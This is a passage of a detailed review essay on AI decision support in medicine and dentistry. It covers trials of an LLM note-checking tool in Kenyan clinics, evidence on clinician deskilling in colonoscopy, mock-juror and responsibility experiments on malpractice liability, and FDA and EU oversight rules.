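| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict. Since they didn't know who had used AI, their disagreement should blur the difference between the groups rather than create one. The physicians also judged the written notes and not the care itself, which is a bigger concern. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study, notes averaged about 600 characters with AI and 490 without it. A clinician who had always given good advice but only now wrote it down would seem to have made fewer errors.

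The colors were only a rough guide to quality. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis ended on red, 35% where it ended on yellow and 21% where it ended on green. Even when treatment ended on green, it had an error in 34% of visits, so a clinician who takes the check mark as approval will be wrongly reassured about a third of the time. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the color.

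#### Coaching

In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good. It then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in training sessions, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

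The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. Coaching probably contributed to the larger reduction, but Penda also fixed the software during that first month, cutting the average response time to under three seconds, and the study can't separate their effects. Clinicians can also clear a red alert by adding words to the note without changing the treatment, so a measure that managers track this closely may improve more than care does.

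Median visit time was 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. At one treatment error avoided per 14 visits, that is about 48 extra minutes per error avoided.

#### Patients' health

In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients answered the call. Patients' own reports can also be misleading. Those given inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

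OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and chose the physicians who rated the notes. Several of its employees are co-authors, and AI Consult runs on its model. OpenAI presents the project as part of its effort to close the gap between what models can do and how people use them. The company had a clear interest in a favorable outcome, although the random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much that could have affected the results.

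### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a later, more independent test at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

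The trial's main outcome was treatment failure, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

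One likely reason the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions is that the two groups weren't spread evenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. If patients there did worse for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw figures would make AI look worse than it was.

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was optimistic for a tool that affects patients only through the clinician's response. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Hospital admissions and deaths were too rare to compare usefully (14 with AI and 17 without), and detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

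As in the first study, experts gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians recorded with AI. Yet specific decisions hardly changed. Among feverish patients, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with AI and 46% without it. Clinicians with AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or to start treating it. AI Consult may have improved notes more than care, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. But spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 that GPT-4o cost.

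Clinicians' response to alerts was again a weak point. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28% of cases, which suggests that most of the unused advice was worth following. Clinicians can still have good reasons to reject an alert. One at Penda complained of getting red alerts about injections even after noting that the patient vomited up all medicine. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

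The control group's clinicians may also have been unusually good, because Penda already audited its clinicians regularly. Some of them may have used AI Consult in the weeks before the trial, since the first study ended on 18 April 2025 and the trial began enrolling in the same network on 22 April. If they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate AI Consult's effect.

Agweyu and colleagues also cite two other randomized trials of LLMs from 2026. Both studied chatbots, not tools that check a clinician's notes in the background. Tao and colleagues tested a chatbot meant to ease the move from primary care to a specialist, and Li and colleagues tested one for primary care that they had designed with the community.

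### Could it work in dentistry?

The closest dental evidence doesn't show what happens when AI checks dentists' decisions during care. The five controlled studies of AI marks used stored X-rays, and Korom and colleagues excluded dental visits. The arithmetic of false alerts would apply to dentists too. For example, software could check each planned filling against the X-ray and warn the dentist if it found no decay. If a dentist planned 100 fillings, ten of them in sound surfaces, software as accurate as the one tested in Amsterdam (55% sensitivity and 99% specificity) would warn about all ten sound surfaces and about 40 of the 90 decayed ones, so four out of five warnings would be false. The real proportion would probably be lower, because decay that needs a filling is usually deeper and easier to detect. A trial would have to record how often dentists changed their plans after a warning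 and what happened to the teeth they left unfilled.

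## Do clinicians lose skill when they work with AI?

Clinicians who use AI every day get less practice at working without it. Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after a period of working with AI. For example, a dentist who has used software for a year to find early decay might miss more of it without the software than they did before they started using it. In a US survey reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

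Students who have always had the software may never acquire the skills that a trained clinician could lose. They may also learn to make the software's mistakes without this showing in an ordinary test score. Suppose the software misses 20 of 100 lesions, and two students working without it also miss 20 each. One student's misses are unrelated to the software's, so she finds 16 of the 20 lesions it misses. The other has learned to ignore the faint shadows that the software ignores, and finds only five of the 20. Both students have a sensitivity of 80%, but the first student and the software could together find 96 lesions, while the second student and the software could find only 85.

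### The Polish colonoscopy study

Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark growths in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 endoscopists (the doctors who perform colonoscopies) had done more than 2,000 procedures and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

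Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they did so in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). This is a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for the procedure, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69).

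The endoscopists may have mainly missed the less dangerous growths. They found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, at about the same rate in both periods (0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after). But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have failed to detect a drop of nearly half.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, of which 734 used AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a busier schedule could have left doctors rushed or tired. But their total workload may have risen much less than the study's count of procedures. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres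 could take more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. The study counted those patients but not the screening work they replaced.

A change in the patients is at least as plausible an explanation. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients into two groups, under 60 and 60 or older, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come.

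The results with AI switched on also suggest that something besides unaided skill changed. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, more than on days without AI but less than the 28.4% before AI was introduced, though the second difference could be due to chance. In 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by an average of eight percentage points. If the software worked that well in Poland and the patients were similar to those seen before, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. Either the endoscopists had also become less watchful with AI on, or there were fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the rates both with and without AI even if no one had lost any skill.

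The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists did about a quarter of the procedures but accounted for about two thirds of the fall. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average, which may explain why rates fell most among the endoscopists who started highest. It doesn't explain why the average for all 19 fell, unless the whole group's rate had been unusually high that autumn.

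Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Osmani suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The AI was on some days and off on others, so they may have come to expect its help and searched less carefully without it. An earlier experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. The Polish researchers had no record of how long the endoscopists spent examining the bowel, which might have shown whether they had become less thorough.

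### The Norwegian study

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

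| | Polish study | Norwegian study |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Average number of procedures with AI per endoscopist | About 39, plus some of the first 100 at each centre | About 134 |
| When the later unaided procedures took place | While AI was in use on other days | After AI was removed |
| What counted as a finding | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
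| Experienced endoscopists' detection rate | 28.4% → 22.4% | 28.3% → 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (margin of error) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced endoscopists' detection rate | None took part | 31.9% → 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (margin of error) | | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

None of the Norwegian changes between the first and last phases was statistically significant. For the experienced endoscopists, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. They are therefore unlikely to have had a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but a loss of three or four points remains possible. The difference between the Polish and Norwegian odds ratios could also be due to chance (p = 0.07, from a rough calculation using the two margins of error).

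Both results could also be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland would have disappeared once the AI was gone. The last phase of their study lasted months, so a few weeks of carelessness at the start would hardly affect the average. Their measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm. If the Polish endoscopists mostly missed small adenomas, the Norwegian study could not have detected a similar loss. And the experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

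A third study, from Japan, followed endoscopists at one centre for three years. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), their detection without AI did not decline, and those who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved. Some of the researchers had developed the AI software. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve through practice, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

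### Do learners acquire the skill?

The Norwegian study also tested its less experienced endoscopists after the AI was removed. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Nearly all of the remaining rise came from a change in who did the procedures, so it is little evidence that the endoscopists kept some of what they had gained. The three with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 of the 476 procedures in the last phase. If all seven had kept their original rates, the group's rate would have been 35.8%.

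The AI therefore helped these endoscopists while it was on, but had no clear benefit afterwards. By the last phase, they had on average about 17 more months of practice than in the first. They may already have reached a plateau, or they may have learned less with the AI than they would have without it. A comparison group that trained over the same months without AI would have shown which explanation was right.

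In dentistry, Ramezanzade and colleagues trained students to use an AI platform for predicting pulp exposure, but did not measure their performance after the AI was removed. Both the trained and the untrained students saw the AI's predictions. Part of the training could have been useful without AI. Students practised judging the distance between decay and pulp on 11 X-rays, with feedback after each, and had to get at least eight right before starting the main task. In that task, the trained students detected 63% of exposures and the untrained students 59%, but the trained students also agreed with the AI more often. They may have become better at reading X-rays or copied more of the AI's answers.

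A 2024 trial by Ayan and colleagues in Turkey comes closer to testing whether students learn from AI. It randomly divided 40 dental students into two groups, one of which trained with software that detects decay between teeth. Both groups took a test before and after. *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Education* (El-Hakim, Anthonappa and Fawzy, 2025) reports that the training significantly improved accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, but not positive predictive value. The students who trained with the software also took longer to mark the X-rays.

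El-Hakim and colleagues don't say in their summary whether the software was off during the final test. If it was, the students had learned something they could use without it, at least in the short term. The trial had no long-term follow-up. Extra practice with correct answers might have helped just as much, though. To show that the software itself was useful for teaching, a trial would need a comparison group that studied the same X-rays with answers from a teacher.

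*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent colonoscopies of six endoscopists who had trained with or without AI. Those who had trained with it scored better on quality measures, but with only six people, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

None of this research tests whether learners pick up a tool's mistakes. In an experiment, misleading AI explanations led medical students to wrong answers, but this doesn't show that students keep making such errors once the explanations are gone.

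### Can some skills safely lapse?

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing some unaided skill need not be harmful. When a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps might concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues call this shift "skill reallocation" and compare it to the effects of calculators and autopilot.

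Arithmetic gives this argument some support. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI is introduced, and afterwards in 32% with it and 22% without it. Their unaided skill has dropped considerably, but patients still do better on average as long as the AI is off for less than 40% of procedures. A hospital would still need a plan for cyberattacks and computer failures, which might be to postpone procedures that aren't urgent.

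The Polish figures don't show such a gain. If AI caused the fall in detection, patients were worse off even when the AI was on, since the detection rate was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. Defenders of skill reallocation would have to show that the endoscopists used the attention they saved to do something else better.

The comparison with a calculator is also weak, because a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong. AI tools miss cancers and suggest wrong diagnoses, and a clinician who supervises one needs enough skill to notice these errors. This skill matters most when the tool fails, but those may be the cases clinicians practice least. In a letter printed alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov give the example of sessile serrated lesions, growths that are harder to see than ordinary adenomas and that AI does less to help doctors find.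 They worry that trainees will look for the AI's marks instead of searching the bowel, and so never learn to recognize what the AI misses.

Van de Sande and colleagues accept that clinicians must be able to recognize when the AI is misleading them. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular work or simulations with the AI off. The remaining disagreement is about which skills clinicians need to keep. An endoscopist who checks AI marks must still be able to find polyps unaided, because the AI leaves no mark on a polyp it misses. A dentist may have less need to stay quick at charting old fillings if software does it accurately and its mistakes are easy to see.

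Nobody has established how much practice without AI clinicians would need to preserve these skills. A small amount might not help, and turning the AI off too often would deprive patients of a useful tool.

### How could a study measure the effect?

Most trials of AI advice ignore the way clinicians change with experience of the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They define four effects that a trial should separate:

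- Immediate effect = result with AI for the first time − result having never had AI
- Habituation effect = result with AI after using it all along − result with AI for the first time
- Global effect = result with AI after using it all along − result having never had AI
- Skilling effect = result without AI after using it until now − result having never had AI

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A negative skilling effect is called deskilling. Suppose endoscopists who have never used AI find adenomas in 28% of patients. With AI they find them in 34% at first, an immediate effect of +6 points, and in 32% after six months, a habituation effect of −2 points. The global effect is +4 points. If the AI is then switched off and they find adenomas in 25% of patients, the skilling effect is −3 points.

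A trial that switched AI on and off for the same doctors could compare 32% with 25% and report a benefit of seven percentage points, when the benefit over never having AI is four. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier colonoscopy trials, in which doctors may have performed worse without AI because they were also using it in other procedures.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning clinicians to have AI throughout, never have it, or start or stop using it at different times. At any point, researchers could compare clinicians who had just lost the AI with those who had never had it. If researchers in Poland had run such a trial, both groups would have experienced the suspension of screening, so its effect would not have been mistaken for deskilling. Researchers could also compare clinicians who stopped at different times to see whether longer use causes a larger loss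 of skill.

Researchers would need to keep testing the clinicians after the AI was removed. If detection recovered within a few weeks, the clinicians had probably become less attentive. A lasting loss would be stronger evidence that their ability had declined. For students, a trial could compare training with AI, training without it, and training with AI plus regular sessions without it. All three groups should take a test without AI at the end of training and again a year later.

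Such a trial would need about 3,400 unaided procedures in each of two groups to detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 25%, and more than that because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. The Polish study had 795 and 648 procedures in its two groups.

Stored cases would be cheaper to use. Dentists in each group could read a fresh set of bitewings every few months with the software off. The sets should include lesions that the software misses, to show whether the dentists are learning to miss them too. However, people who know they are being tested may search more carefully than they do at work. A trial in colonoscopy could therefore use both stored videos and real procedures. If an endoscopist does as well as ever on the videos but finds fewer adenomas in patients when the AI is off, the endoscopist has probably kept the skill but become less attentive.

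## Who is responsible for a decision made with AI?

When a radiologist using AI misses a brain bleed, the patient may blame the radiologist, the hospital that bought the software or the company that made it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, describes the law as unsettled. Traditional doctrine holds clinicians liable, but developers and hospitals also shape decisions made with AI. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% wanted radiologists and manufacturers to share responsibility.

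Who is responsible matters before anyone sues, because clinicians who expect to be blamed for one kind of mistake have a reason to avoid it, even if they then make more mistakes of another kind.

### Does assigning responsibility change decisions?

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, July 2026), Liu and Wu report a randomized experiment. They analyzed results from 96 licensed physicians, 24 in each of four groups, after excluding nine who failed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam and then saw a diagnosis and reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own.

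Three of the groups first read a statement dividing responsibility between clinicians and the AI's developers. The statement gave clinicians full responsibility, split responsibility equally, or used a "dynamic" arrangement that reminded physicians of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. Prompts during each case reinforced the statement.

| Responsibility statement | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
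|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Full | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Equal | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 4 points |

The dynamic group beat the control group by 12.5 points (margin of error 4 to 21). The equal group's lower accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but its overconfidence was much too large to be due to chance. Full responsibility made no clear difference, but within the margin of error, its effect could be anywhere from about nine points worse to ten points better.

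Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often than those in the other two groups. Liu and Wu suggest that equal responsibility let physicians leave some of the thinking to the AI, while the dynamic reminders made them check. Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt, so this explanation is a guess.

If GPT-5.2 was usually right, physicians who changed their answers more often should have outscored the control group, but the equal group scored ten points lower. The paper doesn't report GPT-5.2's accuracy on the ten cases or how many of the changes were improvements. Either figure would help show whether the dynamic group was better at choosing when to follow the AI.

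The dynamic reminder may have worked simply because it told physicians to look again at the right moment. To test this, researchers would need another group that got a reminder to recheck the case that didn't mention responsibility. Nobody in the experiment faced real liability. Physicians might also start to ignore such reminders after a few months, as they do other alerts. Liu and Wu filed their analysis plan in advance but entered the experiment in a trial registry only afterwards. The journal's editor accepted this because the risk of bias seemed low.

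### How jurors judge a missed finding

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied blame by asking more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, published in *NEJM AI*. In one of two invented lawsuits, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest and the patient died. Bernstein's team varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

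For the brain bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was:

- just over 56% when there was no AI
- 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed
- nearly 75% when the AI had found it
- about a third when the AI had also missed it and jurors knew its false omission rate, the share of its "normal" results that are wrong.

The gap between 56% and 50% could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that using AI protects a radiologist when the AI misses the same thing. The increase to nearly 75% is much clearer. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and that learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to radiologists.

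The choice of error rate could matter as much as the decision to disclose one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It misses 10% of the bleeds, or ten scans, and correctly calls 810 scans normal, so only about 1.2% of its normal results are wrong. A lawyer for the radiologist would probably quote the 10% figure, and a lawyer for the patient the 1.2% figure.

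These were individual reactions to short descriptions. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. But lawyers negotiating a settlement have to guess what a jury would do.

People other than jurors also judge clinicians more favorably when they agree with AI. In Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2,000 US adults judged a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The final samples were 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants read about a woman with ovarian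 cancer who was harmed after receiving either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and rated how reasonable the physician's decision was from 1 to 7.

Arranging the average ratings by the dose the patient received separates the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of the treatment.

| Who judged | Dose given | AI had recommended that dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
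| US adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper misprints 6.07 as 60.07.) In every row, the same treatment seemed more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, and four of the six differences are statistically significant. US adults gave slightly more weight to the AI's agreement (0.42 points) than to standard care (0.29 points).

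Some legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would discourage physicians from following AI when it recommends unusual treatment. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the law does not necessarily have this effect. Their results suggest a different problem, that physicians may follow AI to protect themselves. The effects are modest, though, and the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in every group.

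### The incentive to agree

Suppose a radiologist disagrees with 200 AI flags over a year, and two of the flagged patients turn out to have bleeds. Ordering another scan for all 200 patients would probably find both bleeds, but 198 patients would have a scan they didn't need. If the radiologist dismisses all 200 flags, the two patients with bleeds could sue, and the AI's flags would be evidence against the radiologist. The radiologist therefore has an incentive to order the scans, because patients and insurers pay for them, while much of the cost of a lawsuit would fall on the radiologist. Grayson Baird, who worked on the juror experiments, describes this incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

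Fear of liability gives radiologists little reason to doubt an AI that finds nothing, because jurors judge them no more harshly for missing an abnormality the AI also missed than for missing one without AI. Yet trusting the AI in these cases can be dangerous. The Nottingham mammography readers' sensitivity fell sharply on cancers the AI had left unmarked.

Radiologists can reduce their legal risk without deferring to the AI if they can show that they formed their own judgment. In a follow-up experiment published in March 2026, the same research group asked 282 mock jurors about a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI flag. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the scan had been read only once, after the radiologist saw the flag. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag, although the patient suffered the same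 brain damage in both versions.

Reading twice takes longer, and its effect on accuracy is less certain than its effect on jurors. In the experiment with veterinary radiologists, those who read the images before seeing the AI's result did slightly better when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading mainly for legal protection and get little or no improvement in diagnosis.

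A written reason for disagreeing with the AI might also help. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein and his co-author Brian Sheppard recommend careful documentation, although neither experiment tested whether a note reduces blame. Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a lawyer could later see the flag but not the radiologist's reason for dismissing it. A note such as "marked area is a calcified vessel, unchanged since 2023" would record that reason and let a colleague check it. However, writing a note for every false flag would give radiologists another reason to agree with the AI.

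### What do the US and EU rules require?

In the US, some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device and so escapes the oversight that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance on where the line falls. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software must meet four conditions to qualify for the exemption:

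1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

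Software that marks decay on a dental X-ray or a suspicious area on a mammogram fails the first condition, so it is a device. A sepsis alarm is also a device, because it supports an urgent decision. Software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory values can be exempt if it meets the other conditions. An LLM might therefore avoid FDA oversight when it suggests a diagnosis from a patient's notes but not when it marks the patient's X-ray, even though a physician may find the mark easier to check than the diagnosis.

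For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed. For each patient, the software should also show relevant details such as missing data. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the woman's records. It was trained on 100,000 cases, but it counts as a device because the clinician can't tell which of the woman's details it used or which mattered most.

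The guidance also warns of automation bias, which it treats as worse in urgent situations, so software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition. Cooley, a law firm that advises software companies, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA's only citation on the bias is a 2004 aeronautics article. There is some newer medical evidence, but it is weak. The pathologists with a ten-second countdown relied on AI only slightly more than those without one. The rule makes sense even without the bias, since clinicians making urgent decisions may not have time to review the software's advice.

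The FDA also relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. Under its 2022 guidance, software had to offer several options, according to Cooley. Now the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The change may do little harm, because in an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice from GPT-4 more often when it listed five diagnoses than when it gave only one.

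The European Union requires human oversight of high-risk AI and does not treat that oversight as grounds for exemption. High-risk AI includes AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

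These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028. (For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, the date is 2 December 2027.)

Both sets of rules deal mainly with what clinicians are able to do. A developer can supply every explanation the FDA recommends without showing that the explanations help clinicians catch more errors, though the FDA says some developers may need to test usability. Knowing about automation bias does not guarantee that clinicians will catch errors either. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, even physicians trained in AI did worse when some of the advice was wrong.

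### What do dentists owe their patients?

Dentists' general professional duties already cover much of what could go wrong with AI. Under the American Dental Association's code of ethics, dentists should explain proposed treatment and reasonable alternatives so that patients can take part in the decision. Unnecessary treatment is unethical under the code, whatever the dentist's employment arrangement or contract. In the UK, the General Dental Council's standards require dental professionals to obtain valid consent and to put patients' interests before those of any business. Dentists therefore can't excuse unnecessary fillings by blaming the software or an employer that presses for more of them.

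These duties don't establish whether a dentist must tell patients about the software. *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research* (Mihut, Cristache and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 sources on this question. The sources consistently recommend telling patients that AI is involved, who is accountable for the decision, and how uncertain or biased the software may be. Most are ethical arguments, regulations or narrative reviews, and there is little evidence on how dentists disclose AI in practice or how disclosure affects patients.

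Mihut and colleagues also separate two kinds of consent that a single form could easily blur. A patient may agree to let a company train software on her X-rays but not to let software influence her treatment, or the reverse.

A patient learns very little from being told only that "we use AI." If the software has marked a tooth, she needs to know whether the dentist agrees, what else supports the finding and what would happen if they waited. A dentist could say, "The software marked this spot. I think it's early decay, but it hasn't reached the dentin, so I'd like to use fluoride and take another X-ray next year." If the dentist disagrees with the mark, telling her lets her ask for a second opinion, but it could also worry her needlessly. The juror experiments also give the dentist a reason not to mention the disagreement. A trial could compare these ways of telling patients and measure what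 they understand, which treatment they choose and whether they regret it.

### Is a clinician's review a reliable safeguard?

Hospitals and software companies often promise that a clinician will review every AI output. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue in *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark* (JAMA, 2024) that health systems shouldn't depend on clinicians' vigilance to catch AI errors, because it is unreliable.

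The experiments in which clinicians accepted wrong advice support them. In one, primary-care physicians missed an average of two thirds of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in one of every 200 drafts, and a physician who misses errors at the same rate spends a minute checking each draft. The physician will catch about one error for every ten hours of checking, while two others reach patients. Errors this rare might also be harder to catch than the far more frequent ones in the experiment.

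Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues add that a clinician's review of AI recommendations can exist in name only. A company may sell its product as decision support, but a clinician under pressure to see more patients may adopt the recommendations with little thought. If nobody had time to assess the reasons for a recommendation, the software has in effect made the decision, and calling it decision support makes it harder to say who is responsible.

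They nevertheless want clinicians to oversee AI at every stage. In their example, an algorithm recommends sending a patient home with physical therapy because the medical record suggests that this is safe. But the patient can't walk on level ground, and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and more stairs up to the bedroom. A clinician who has talked to the patient can stop the discharge. This kind of review relies on information the algorithm lacks, so it may work better than asking the clinician to find a rare mistake in a long series of good drafts.

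Another reason to keep the clinician accountable is that patients need someone who can explain a decision and change it. Clinicians might also check AI output less if they had no responsibility for its errors, and the poor results of the equal-responsibility group weakly support this concern. But the same experiment found no clear benefit from telling physicians that they were fully responsible. Accountability may motivate clinicians to look for errors, but they also need the time and information to find them.

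The two positions require different things of the people involved, though a hospital could adopt both.

| | If vigilance is unreliable | If the clinician remains accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test how many errors get past clinicians at a normal workload, and prevent or block the most dangerous ones | Show the basis for each recommendation, its error rates and any missing data, and make it easy to overrule |
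| Employers | Check random samples of cases for missed errors, and take responsibility for choosing the tool and its threshold | Allow time for checking, and never penalize a clinician for a reasonable disagreement |
| Clinicians | Report errors and near misses, and concentrate on cases where they know something the AI doesn't | Form their own judgement, record reasons for important disagreements and explain the decision to the patient |

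Responsibility is hardest to assign for errors that most careful clinicians would miss. In both the US and Germany, courts judge malpractice by what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances. Most of the physicians in the message experiment missed each planted error. If that happened with real patients, it would be hard to argue that any one of them had been unusually careless. Common practice can still be negligent, and a physician who never opened the draft would have no excuse. But the hospital chose the software, set the workload and could have measured how many errors got through. Holding it responsible for the errors that careful physicians miss would give it a reason to measure them.
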